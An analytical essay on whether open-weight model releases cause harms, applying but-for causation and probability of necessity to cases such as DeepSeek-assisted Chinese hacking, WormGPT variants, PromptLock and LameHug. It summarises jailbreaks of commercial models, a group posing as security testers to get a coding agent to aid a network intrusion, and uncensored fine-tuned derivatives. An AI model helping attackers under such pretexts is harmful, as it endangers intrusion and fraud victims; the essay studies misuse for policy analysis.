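# Did an open model release cause the harm? Errors of causal attribution in arguments about misuse

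## What it means to say that a release caused a harm

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. When a developer publishes such a model and a scam, a cyberattack or an abusive image later comes to light, people often say that the publication caused it. Whether they are right is a question of causal attribution, like those epidemiologists face when a patient falls ill after taking a drug and courts face when they assign liability. The answer depends on several separate facts, and it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of all.

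OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) is a typical headline from a public database of AI incidents. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models. According to the AI-generated summary under the headline, hackers more than doubled their attacks "by integrating" DeepSeek into their operations. The underlying Bloomberg story, which ran in India as Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), supports a sequence in time but not this causal claim. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, found that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks *since* they began giving work to AI, and researchers could not always identify which AI the groups had used.

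The headline could mean that hackers used the model, that the model helped them, or that there would have been less hacking if DeepSeek had never published its weights. Logs from the hackers' machines can establish the first claim. Whether the model helped depends on what the hackers could do before they had it. The third claim depends on what the same hackers would have done if the weights had stayed private, which nobody can observe.

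### Weights, services and derivatives

A model's weights are the numbers, billions of them in a modern language model, that are set during training and determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking anyone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. People loosely call such models "open source", although most developers withhold the training data and pipeline. The developer of a closed model also withholds the weights, and outsiders use the model by sending requests to the developer's servers.

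Open-weight models also run on other people's servers, and many arguments about misuse go wrong on this point. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, noted in a discussion of privacy that an organisation can run DeepSeek's models on machines it controls or reach them through an API, a programming interface to a hosted service. A hacker who pays for DeepSeek's own API is using an open-weight model, but through a service that the company could have sold without publishing any weights. The operator of a hosted service can also watch for abuse, limit requests and close accounts.

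For questions of causation, a release is the publication of particular weights on a particular date, which may be well after the model's first use. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI, first gave its model GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then widened access and opened an API, and published the full weights last.

Once the weights are out, other people build on them. The original is then a base model, and each version that someone makes by further training or editing is a derivative, often with a new name. Derivatives matter because they let people use changes they couldn't make themselves. An ordinary user may not know how to remove the safety training from a model, but a professional team can do it once and publish the result for anyone to download. A single base model can also be used in many products whose users have never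 heard of it.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists the inability to withdraw weights and the inability to monitor their use among the distinctive properties of open models. Tse and colleagues call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also cannot trace an act of misuse back to its source. Cost remains a practical limit, because the largest open-weight models need a great deal of hardware. The researchers whom Bloomberg interviewed had yet to record an incident involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model that they think is too expensive for hackers to run.

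### The argument in seven premises

Written out in full, the claim that a release caused a harm has seven premises:

1. A real harm occurred.
2. Someone used an AI model in bringing it about.
3. The model was the one that the claim names, or a derivative of it.
4. The user reached it through the released weights, on their own machine or through a third party that runs those weights, and not through a service that would have existed anyway.
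5. The release came before the use.
6. The model's abilities contributed to the harm.
7. Without the release, the harm would have been less likely, smaller or later.

The evidence in the DeepSeek story covers this list unevenly. According to the fuller text in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs from hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, so the evidence of use is good. The model's identity is less certain in some cases. A group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write exploit code (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), but another, Huapi, used a Chinese model that was only "likely" DeepSeek. Bloomberg's reporters do not say whether any group downloaded weights or used DeepSeek's hosted service. The model's contribution also varied. Writing exploits is plainly closer to the harm than collecting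 1,000 internet addresses and mapping a company's domains, which a third group, Teleboyi, had the model do.

The story gives mixed evidence about what would have happened without DeepSeek's models. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, said that Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and has weak guardrails, and that Western models are in demand but their guardrails take much more effort to bypass. This suggests that these hackers would have found their work less convenient without DeepSeek. But some of their peers had already made that effort. A company that sells hacking software consulted ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank, and a group called Slime22 posed as an engineer running security tests to get Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help it move through a Taiwanese firm's network.

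A smaller case is better documented but still leaves the last premise open. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes an operation run from Zhuhai, in southern China, by a person who called himself a binary security researcher. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had the hacker's session logs and configuration files, and concluded that DeepSeek was the main reasoning model in the attack phase. The model ran inside Hermes Agent, software that lets a model carry out long sequences of actions. The agent searched on its own for known flaws, downloaded public exploit code and tried to break in, but its attempts against two products, Langflow and n8n, failed. The hacker took data manually through a flaw in a Citrix product. No target was fully compromised.

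The same hacker had also configured four other Chinese models, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, and had tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In this case investigators know with unusual confidence which model was used, and that several alternatives were available. But a list of installed tools does not show whether any of the alternatives would have worked equally well.

The sections that follow test these premises against cases from 2023 to 2026.

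### But-for causes and the probability of necessity

The effect of a release is a difference between two outcomes:

$$\text{effect} = \text{harm with the release} - \text{harm without it}$$

Only the first term is ever on record. The second is the counterfactual, and an analyst has to estimate it. (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues call the difference marginal risk when the comparison is with closed models or older technology such as web search.)

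For a single event, lawyers use a yes-or-no version of the same comparison. A but-for cause is one without which the outcome would not have happened. In *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a court should "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". It added that events often have several but-for causes, as when both drivers contribute to a car accident. So a release can be a but-for cause of a fraud without making the fraudster, who is also a but-for cause, any less guilty.

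The analyst has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the release. Removing one hacker's access to the model is a different counterfactual and can give a different answer, because that hacker looks for another tool. Without the release, nobody outside the developer gets the weights, any derivative of them, or any third-party service that runs them, though the developer's own hosted service may carry on as before.

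Certainty is rarely available. *Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) takes the case of Anders, who had a vaccination and then developed an inflammation of the heart muscle. No one can establish for certain whether the vaccine was responsible, so the aim becomes to estimate a probability from data on similar people. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, define the quantity in question as the probability of necessity:

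$$PN = P(\text{no harm if there had been no exposure} \mid \text{exposure and harm both occurred})$$

With the release as the exposure, this is the chance that a harm which did occur would not have occurred without the release. The condition after the bar is important. The calculation starts from cases where the harm has already happened, and for that reason frequency data alone cannot pin the number down, even from a perfect experiment. What data can do is set limits. Let RR, the relative risk, be the rate of harm among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed. If nothing else that affects the harm separates the two groups, then

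$$PN \geq 1 - \frac{1}{RR}$$

An exposure that doubles the risk has a probability of necessity of at least one half, and courts have often treated a relative risk above two as the threshold for legal responsibility.

The formula may not apply directly to TeamT5's figure of "more than doubled", from which it would attribute at least half of the recent attacks to AI. The groups chose when to adopt AI, and those already expanding, with more staff or new orders, may also have been more likely to adopt new tools. Tian and Pearl show that the formula then needs a correction, which can be many times larger than the bias it corrects for. Even if half of the attacks were due to AI, that share would reflect AI in general, including ChatGPT and Claude Code, rather than DeepSeek's weights specifically.

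Doubt about whether the attacker used the model further lowers the probability that the release caused the harm. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) deals with cases where the harm is certain but the exposure is not. The analyst multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the exposure occurred, given the harm. Suppose investigators think it 60 percent likely that an attacker used a model's released weights, and 25 percent likely that, if so, the attack would not have happened without the release. The probability that the release was necessary for the attack is then 0.60 × 0.25, or 15 percent. Even when each step is more likely than not, the product can be below 50 percent.

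### One incident and the overall rate

The claim "this release caused that breach" can be true when "this release increased the number of breaches" is false, and the reverse is also possible, although the two sound like the same claim at different scales.

*Probabilities of Causation* uses an invented lawsuit over a painkiller to show that a drug with a tiny average effect can still have caused every death among its users. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who receive the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 who do not. The manufacturer can argue from this that the drug accounts for only one in eight deaths among those who take it. Outside the trial, where people choose for themselves, 2 of 1,000 users and 28 of 1,000 non-users die, a total of 30 deaths among 2,000 people. The trial's rate of 14 per 1,000 implies that 28 would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The drug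 therefore added two deaths, and since only two users died, it must have killed both. The probability of necessity is 100 percent. None of the users who died would have died anyway, because the terminally ill patients in this invented population had all avoided the drug.

People who commit crimes with AI also choose their tools. An uplift trial randomly gives some volunteers a model and others a baseline tool, so it measures the model's average effect on volunteers. That average may differ from the effect on the people who sought the model out.

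A release could also be a but-for cause of one breach while reducing the total number of breaches, because defenders use open-weight models to find flaws and respond to intrusions. The victim of that breach would have a fair complaint against the release, even though a regulator concerned with the total would have no reason to regret it.

The two claims also serve different decisions. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025) distinguishes what would have happened to Alice, who has diabetes, had she not taken a certain drug from what would happen if she were to take it. A court looking back at an incident needs to answer the first kind of question, while a developer deciding whether to publish weights needs to answer the second. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that an accidental release of Claude Mythos,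 a closed Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". That claim is about the overall rate, so no single hack could confirm or refute it.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 scam campaigns used an open-weight model after its release, and 85 of them would have run anyway with another tool. The release added 15 campaigns, so the probability of necessity for a campaign picked at random from the 100 is 15 percent. A headline that attributes all 100 campaigns to the release overstates the number added by a factor of more than six.

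This treats the other 85 as unaffected, and they may not be. Suppose each would have found 40 victims with the substitute tool, which makes 3,400 victims in a world without the release. The effect on the number of victims then depends on how well the campaigns do with the model:

| With the released model | Victims per campaign | Victims with the release | Victims without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
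| Campaigns do as well as with the substitute | 40 | 4,000 | 3,400 | +600 |
| Campaigns reach or persuade more people | 60 | 6,000 | 3,400 | +2,600 |
| Campaigns do worse, because the model is cheap but weak | 30 | 3,000 | 3,400 | −400 |

If the model raises the yield to 60 victims per campaign, the 15 added campaigns account for only 900 of the 2,600 extra victims. The other 1,700 come from campaigns that would have run anyway, so a count of added campaigns leaves them out. The probability of necessity also depends on how the harm is described. It is still 15 percent for "this campaign took place", but for "this person lost money" it averages at least 43 percent across the victims, since 2,600 of the 6,000 are extra.

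Timing can reduce the effect further. If the 15 added campaigns would have started six months later with some other model, the release caused only six months of their activity.

The negative row is more plausible than it looks, since scammers may well accept a weaker tool that costs little and never refuses. In that row, fifteen campaigns with 450 victims between them exist only because of the release, but the total number of victims is lower than it would have been without it.

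## Which model was used, and how it was reached

The best-known AI product made for criminals is WormGPT, a chatbot that went on sale in June 2023 on Hack Forums, an underground site. Its seller, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer called Rafael Morais, told Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had used GPT-J since its launch. GPT-J is a 6-billion-parameter model that the research group EleutherAI published in 2021. If Morais's account is correct, WormGPT was not built on Meta's LLaMA, although the timing could lead people to suspect it was, because LLaMA's weights had leaked a few months before WormGPT went on sale.

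If Morais told the truth, WormGPT is evidence about the release of GPT-J but not about any later release. He would have had his model even if Meta had kept LLaMA's weights secret. The dates support him only in part. Simonovich (2025) writes in *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* that Morais reportedly began work in February 2023, before the leak, and announced the project in March. Llama 2 was not published until July 2023, too late for the version that went on sale in June. But LLaMA was in circulation by then, and a developer can swap one model for another without telling customers, so only Morais's word rules out a switch to LLaMA.

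The developer's word is weak evidence that WormGPT was built on GPT-J. He declined to tell Krebs where the models behind it came from, and he put his own share of the work at 30 to 35 percent. Later writers repeated the claim. Unit 42 wrote that WormGPT was "reportedly" built on GPT-J, while Simonovich stated it as fact. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) might have settled the question in *Malla*, a study of criminal AI services, because their software could recognise six models, including GPT-J. But they paid for WormGPT and never received access.

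It is also unclear how much anyone used WormGPT. Morais claimed roughly 200 paying customers, and Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in payments to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. But some buyers complained on the forums that they had paid and received nothing, and by Simonovich's account the service had shut down more than a month before the last payments arrived. A working product did exist, since the security company SlashNext used it to write a fake-invoice email. The payments show that there was demand for such a product, but not that anybody lost money to an email it wrote.

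### One name, several models

WormGPT closed on 8 August 2023, the day Krebs published Morais's name, and other sellers then used the name WormGPT. Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, gained access to two chatbots that sellers on another underground site, BreachForums, were offering as WormGPT. One, which a seller called xzin0vich had advertised in October 2024, ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. The other, which a seller called keanu had advertised in February 2025, used Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, through the Grok API.

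Customers knew both products by the same name, but only the Mixtral version could be evidence about an open release. Keanu's version was a set of instructions wrapped around a closed model, and nobody needed downloadable weights to make it. (xAI had published the weights of an early version, Grok-1, in 2024, so the name "Grok" would not settle this without the evidence about the API.)

How xzin0vich got access to Mixtral is less certain. Simonovich thinks xzin0vich had probably trained the model further on criminal material, which would normally require the weights. But companies also sold Mixtral as a hosted service, and a Telegram chatbot looks the same to its customers either way. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* described both as "commercial" models. Both do come from companies, but an argument about open weights depends on the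 distinction between open weights and hosted access, which the word "commercial" leaves out.

Unit 42 later found another product under the WormGPT name, WormGPT 4, on sale from late September 2025 at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. Its developers neither confirm nor deny that they trained their own model. The maker of KawaiiGPT, a free rival that appeared in July 2025, says it is custom-built, but a message from the maker to users mentions work involving "Grok / Claude", and Claude is a closed model. Anyone who cites WormGPT as a case of open-weight misuse therefore needs to specify which product they mean and how they know which model it used.

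### What stood behind the criminal services

The *Malla* study was the first systematic attempt to find out which models such services used, and is now mainly a record of 2023. Lin and colleagues searched nine underground markets and forums with 145 keywords, covering the period from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, to October 2023. They found 14 services for sale among 13,353 listings and obtained samples of nine. They also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two public websites where people can build a chatbot on top of an existing model, and kept 198 projects that produced usable malicious code, phishing emails or scam pages when asked.

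| Model behind the project | Status | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 | Closed | 174 |
| Anthropic Claude-instant | Closed | 14 |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Closed | 6 |
| Anthropic Claude-2-100k | Closed | 2 |
| Pygmalion-13B | Open-weight | 2 |

Of the 198 projects, 196 used closed models and two used Pygmalion-13B, a derivative of Meta's LLaMA-13B. Those two are better evidence about LLaMA's weights than WormGPT is. Lin and colleagues also identified the models behind seven of the services for sale. Six used closed OpenAI models, and the seventh, FreedomGPT, used Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a derivative of Meta's Llama 2.

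Lin and colleagues write that criminals frequently used "uncensored" models. Not all of these were open-weight, although many people take the word to mean that. Two of the four models the paper classes as uncensored are Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which customers could reach only through OpenAI's API. When OpenAI retired both in January 2024, three criminal services, WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT, stopped working. Retiring the models would not have stopped these services if they had run on downloaded weights.

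The count of 196 out of 198 shows that most of the criminal chatbots on offer in 2023, or at least most of those that researchers could find and open, did not need published weights. It does not show that criminals in general preferred closed models by such a margin. Poe and FlowGPT decide which models their users can build on, so the count partly reflects which models were available. The study would also have missed anyone who ran a model at home and told nobody.

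Lin and colleagues also looked for harm and found none they could trace. They compared their samples' output with 71 real phishing emails and 36,343 real phishing pages, and no pair was similar enough to suggest a common source. Nobody had previously reported the malicious code to VirusTotal, where people submit suspicious files. The test was weak, since a criminal who typed a different request would have got different text. Even so, we can't infer that these services harmed anyone just because they were for sale.

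Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, mapped how 17,104 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, were derived from one another, and classed 11,598 of them as uncensored. They then looked for uses of these models and found 52 web applications, of which 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. On three underground forums, 32 of 16,106 listings involved such models.

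The figure of 11,598 models is easy to misread because about three quarters of them are compressed versions of other models, made to fit on smaller machines. The list also includes Mistral-7B-v0.1, a general-purpose base model with no built-in moderation and more than 19 million downloads. Nobody knows how many of those downloads led to misuse, so the download count shouldn't be treated as a measure of it.

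Together, the two studies can't show that criminals moved from closed to open models between 2023 and 2025, because the 2025 study began with uncensored open-weight models and searched for applications that used them. That method could not have found criminal services that ran only on closed models. Of the 52 applications, 71 percent also offered censored or closed models, so an investigator who knew that a criminal had used one of these sites would still not know which model wrote a particular text.

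More recent surveys of the underground market mostly point to closed models. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a market that has settled around selling access to commercial models through jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the models' safety rules. Rapid7 lists fine-tuned open-weight models alongside jailbreaks and wrappers around commercial services. ReliaQuest found some forum users switching to uncensored open-weight models and others jailbreaking commercial ones.

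However, surveys of sellers miss people who run such models themselves, because these people buy nothing the surveys could count. In 12 of the 32 forum listings that Lin and colleagues found in 2025, experienced users explained to others how to do this instead of paying for a criminal service.

### PromptLock and FraudGPT

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. According to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first ‘AI-powered’ ransomware*, PromptLock used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released earlier that month. The malware ran the model locally through Ollama, a program for using downloaded models, and had it write the scripts that searched for files, copied them and encrypted them.

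PromptLock was a research prototype, so there was no crime. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains that ESET learned this two days after the announcement. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate at New York University's engineering school, had built PromptLock with colleagues to demonstrate that a language model could carry out a complete attack on its own. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* reported that the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during testing without clearly marking it as academic work, and that it did not function outside the laboratory. Apart from the lack of a crime, the case was close to perfect for an argument against OpenAI's release, because investigators had identified the model with certainty, the program used the downloaded weights, and the release had come first.

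ESET said early on that PromptLock looked like a proof of concept. CyberInsider repeated that caution in its article, but its headline still placed the ransomware "in the wild". The Hacker News (2025) added the correction as an update to its story, where people who had already read the first version were unlikely to see it. PromptLock is still useful evidence of what gpt-oss-20b can do, but it cannot be an example of harm from the release, because the first premise, that a real harm occurred, is false.

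Sellers advertised FraudGPT in 2023 as a rival to WormGPT, but the model may not exist. Researchers at Cisco Talos negotiated with its seller and received a username and password that did not work. The seller then asked for cryptocurrency in exchange for software to get past the login page. Talos concluded that there was no working product and that the seller was cheating would-be customers, several of whom reported the same experience. Lin and colleagues had also paid for FraudGPT and received nothing. People did lose money over FraudGPT, but to an ordinary scam that did not require a language model.

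### Weights or a hosted service

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, identified a phishing campaign against government bodies that carried malware called LameHug. The team's alert, quoted in Security Affairs' *LameHug*, links the campaign with "moderate" confidence to the Russian hacking group APT28. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the malware sent task descriptions through Hugging Face's API to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware contained no model of its own. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques, Qwen returned one-line Windows commands. LameHug ran them to collect system information and documents, which it sent to the attackers' servers.

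LameHug used Qwen through Hugging Face, so nobody needed to download the weights for this attack. Few of the victims' computers could have run them, since 32 billion parameters take up about 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. Hugging Face could offer the model only because Alibaba had published the weights. Otherwise, the attackers would have had to use Alibaba's own API or choose another model. LameHug therefore satisfies the premise about access, by way of a third party that ran the released weights. It also shows that misuse of an open-weight model can be interrupted in some cases, since Hugging Face was in a position to cut the malware off.

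The configuration files of the Zhuhai hacker whom Unit 42 investigated in 2026 show that Hermes Agent sent requests for his main model directly to DeepSeek's own API. That service did not depend on a release, so this case, unlike LameHug, does not meet the premise. Unit 42 also does not name the version of DeepSeek's model, so nobody could say which release to blame. The case is much better evidence about the controls on DeepSeek's service. Unit 42 thinks the hacker chose DeepSeek because those controls were minimal.

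Press coverage also made the model's role in the harm unclear. Poireault opens his article by reporting that the hacker used language models to compromise systems in Asia, but the hacker carried out the confirmed intrusions manually. Besides the Citrix thefts, which hit three organisations, he executed commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a programming tool. The model may have helped indirectly, since he used DeepSeek to sort news of recent software flaws, but Unit 42 treats the manual campaigns as separate from the autonomous ones.

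The hacker's files also show that he had configured the four other Chinese models through Qwen Code, a tool he had barely used, which connected to an Alibaba service. Three of those models, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax, come from Alibaba's competitors. Alibaba may have been able to host them because their weights are public, or because it had contracts that would have existed even if the weights had not been released. The files don't show which, and the premise about access depends on the answer.

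### Shared lineage

In January 2025 DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model far too large for an ordinary computer, together with six smaller models. It made the smaller ones by further training two open-weight models from Meta's Llama family and four from Alibaba's Qwen family on text that R1 had written, a process known as distillation. Ollama listed these smaller models under the name "deepseek-r1", so many people who thought they were running DeepSeek's model on a laptop were in fact running a modified Llama or Qwen.

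Suppose a scammer writes messages with the smaller Llama version, which has 8 billion parameters. A critic might blame Meta's release of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek's release of the distilled model, or DeepSeek's release of R1. The but-for test requires removing these releases one at a time.

A headline would name R1, but its release is the easiest to rule out as a cause. DeepSeek made the distilled models with its own copy of R1 and could have published them while keeping R1 private. If DeepSeek had withheld the distilled model, the scammer could have used plain Llama 3.1. The distilled model's release therefore matters only if the extra training helped, which is likely for a mathematics problem but doubtful for a short message that mainly has to sound natural. If Meta had never published Llama 3.1, DeepSeek would still have had its Qwen versions, including one with 7 billion parameters. On these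 assumptions, the scam did not depend on any one of the three releases. An investigator can use a model's ancestry to identify which releases to test, but still has to test whether each one mattered.

The result changes when a derivative supplies something that the crime required and the base model lacked. Lin and colleagues measured how often models complied with harmful requests before and after modification. The rate was 78 percent for models that had been trained further and 21 percent for the models they started from. If a crime required a model that would not refuse, whoever retrained the model supplied that compliance. The developer of the base model supplied the general ability and made the retraining possible. Both releases can then be but-for causes of the crime.

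Compression lowered the rate only slightly, from 72 percent to 68 percent. A compressed copy can let someone with a cheaper computer run the model, but the model's abilities and its tendency to use them both come from the original.

Merging can leave a model with no single parent. People made 744 of the uncensored models in the 2025 study by combining the weights of several other models, and one model for role-play and storytelling combined six, two of them uncensored. Sellers can also hide a model's origin. Muah.AI, a sexual role-play service with more than 14,000 active users, offered models called "LLMv1 (NSFW)" and "LLMv2 (NSFW)". From discussions among its users, Lin and colleagues worked out that both were from a series called Dolphin, one derived from Mistral 7B and the other from Llama 3. Subscribers on the more expensive plans could also choose GPT-4 or DeepSeek R1, so a harmful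 text from Muah.AI might have come from an open-weight model by any of three developers or from a closed model.

### How far to trust evidence of identity

Investigators have five main kinds of evidence about which model someone used. In rough order from weakest to strongest, they are the seller's claim, a chatbot's statement about itself, technical traces, recovered files and the provider's logs.

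Sellers have a commercial reason to mislead customers about which model they use, because someone planning a crime will pay more for a private model than for a disguised ChatGPT that sends data to OpenAI. The creator of Xanthorox, a criminal toolkit, claimed that it ran custom-built models on dedicated servers without outside companies' APIs, according to Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that it actually ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini. An analyst who believed the creator could easily have counted Xanthorox as a case of open-weight misuse.

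A chatbot's account of itself is only slightly better, because it depends on the chatbot's training and on the instructions its operator has given it. In late 2024 users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 model often called itself ChatGPT, probably because its training data contained text that ChatGPT had written. Simonovich identified the two WormGPT successors largely from what the chatbots said about themselves, but he also obtained their hidden instructions. These deserve more weight than the chatbots' answers, because the sellers wrote them to control the model and did not intend customers to read them.

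In the Mixtral case, the hidden instructions named Mixtral, and the chatbot gave correct details of Mixtral's internal design. These details do not confirm the identification on their own, because Mistral had published the design and a different model could have learned it from its training data, although TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) reported that they "confirmed" it. Simonovich's phrase, "high confidence", seems about right given the instructions and the details together.

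Technical traces include model names in network traffic and patterns in a model's output. Lin and colleagues used both for the *Malla* study. They found the label "gpt-3.5-turbo" in the traffic of a service called EscapeGPT, and they trained a classifier on 15,114 responses to identify models from their text and code. The classifier had a precision and recall of 0.87, but it could only choose among six models, so it would have misidentified any other.

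Model labels in traffic can also be false. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes resellers who charge for an advanced model and pass the request to a cheaper one. When the German research centre CISPA tested a reseller's "Gemini-2.5" on multiple-choice medical questions, the product scored 37 percent, while the real model scored almost 84 percent through Google's API. Criminals who buy from such resellers may be wrong about which model they are using. The Zhuhai hacker reached Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy, so the model names in his settings for those two tools do not prove which models answered him. His use of DeepSeek is much less doubtful because he contacted it directly.

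Recovered files are the best evidence of how a model was reached, because a configuration file or a piece of malware usually contains the address of the service it contacts. Investigators relied on such files for the identifications in the PromptLock, LameHug and DeepSeek cases. They often need luck to get them. Unit 42 got the Zhuhai hacker's files because he told his AI agent to start a file server, and it exposed his entire home directory to the internet.

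Even then the record was incomplete, because he had emptied some of his folders and restricted the storage of Codex conversations on his machine. Unit 42 saw signs that he had used Codex for exploit development but could not verify it. Investigators also cannot always tell from a file who wrote it or why. ESET correctly identified the model PromptLock used, but initially mistook PromptLock, a university experiment, for the work of criminals.

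A provider's logs can show what a user asked, when, from which account, and whether the model refused. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests from an account it believes belonged to this hacker, and had then disabled the account. Google could likewise contradict the creator of Xanthorox because the accounts were its own. Outsiders can rarely check such statements, and a company has its reputation to consider when it decides which cases to publish.

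The account holder may also be innocent, because the logs for a stolen API key lead to the victim of the theft. API keys are the passwords that programs use to reach a hosted model. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers regularly steal them from poorly secured software, and Sophos observed people on underground forums selling keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no provider logs, and usually leaves files only on a machine that investigators never see. The best evidence in this ranking is therefore available mainly for hosted models. A tally of confirmed cases will undercount those in which the criminal ran the model privately, and the tally alone is not enough to estimate how many are missing.

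## Whether the timing fits

Nobody can use a model's weights before they are available, so an investigator can rule out a release as the cause by showing that the misuse came first. This can be difficult because a release and a harm each have several dates, and press reports often give the least useful ones.

### Which dates to compare

A developer may announce a model, open a hosted service and publish the weights on three different days, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Derivatives come later still, or at the same moment. The dates for LLaMA, the language model that Meta offered to approved researchers in 2023, look quite different from those for DeepSeek's R1:

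| Event | LLaMA | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 24 February 2023 | 20 November 2024, as a preview |
| Hosted service | None from Meta | Preview on 20 November 2024, full model on 20 January 2025 |
| Weights | Approved researchers from 24 February 2023, everyone from the leak on 3 March | 20 January 2025 |
| First well-known derivative | Alpaca, 13 March 2023 | Six distilled models, 20 January 2025 |

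The relevant date is when the weights first became available to the person who caused the harm, whoever supplied them. A hacker who used the R1 preview in December 2024 did so through DeepSeek's own service, so the open release in January played no part. With LLaMA, the more likely mistake is to rule the model out wrongly. Meta never offered the original weights to the general public, so someone who checked only its official releases would find nothing before Llama 2 in July 2023 and might conclude that a fraudster in April of that year could not have had a Meta model.

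Someone prepares a harm, carries it out and is discovered before a journalist or a security company reports it. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026) describes an intrusion campaign that the security company Hunt.io found in June 2026. Hunt.io told the victims on 6 July and waited seven days to publish. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) followed on 16 July. Hunt.io had found the campaign through servers connected with TencShell, malware that Cato Networks described in May, so some of the preparation probably dates from the spring. If a developer had published a new model on 1 July, anyone going by the news date would have thought the model came out two weeks before the attacks.

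The delay between an attack and the published report can be much longer. Bloomberg's story about Chinese hackers and DeepSeek appeared on 24 August 2026, but the most recent screenshots it cites from a company selling hacking software date from February. The OECD's incident database lists TeamT5's claim under 24 August. Its entry on the Zhuhai hacker, *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), is listed under 30 July, the date of the report about him. A chart of such entries by month would show when people published stories about attacks, which may be a poor guide to when the attacks happened.

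People make two distinct errors with these dates. One is to blame a release for something that was already under way when the weights came out. The release may still have made matters worse afterwards, since criminals can add a new model to an existing operation, but it cannot explain the part that came before. The other error is to treat any rise after a release as its effect:

$$\text{claimed effect} = \text{rate after the release} - \text{rate before it}$$

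This is correct only if the rate would otherwise have stayed where it was.

### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

On 3 March 2023, a week after Meta announced LLaMA, a user of the image board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download it. (OODA Loop, a security news site, dates the leak to late February, perhaps confusing it with the announcement.) Three months later, on 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and the senior Republican of a subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg. Their US Senate letter (2023) warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations, harassment and obscene material involving children.

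Most of the senators' examples of actual misuse concerned other models. Their cases of malware, phishing and financial fraud involved ChatGPT, which is closed. They had less evidence about LLaMA. It would write a note in which someone poses as a person's son and asks for money, a request that ChatGPT refused. People had used it to write Tinder profiles and automate Tinder conversations. Stanford had also built a chatbot, Alpaca, on LLaMA but soon took down the public demonstration because it gave false and troubling answers. None of this was a crime, and Alpaca may not have depended on the leak, since academics could apply to Meta for the weights.

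The letter also contains a clear case of the first error. The senators wrote that people had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022, to make pornographic deepfakes of real people, "which disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". Their source for the number is a 2019 Fast Company article, which gives it as the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. Stable Diffusion may well have added to the problem, but a figure published nearly three years before its release cannot be evidence of that.

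The senators were more careful about LLaMA's future. They wrote that the full scope of abuse "remains to be seen" and that it was "easy to imagine" spammers adopting the model. WormGPT went on sale that same month, but its seller named a different base model. The strongest link to LLaMA is therefore the two chatbots in Lin and colleagues' *Malla* study that ran on a derivative of LLaMA-13B. The leak cannot account for FreedomGPT, which used Llama 2, because Meta published that model deliberately.

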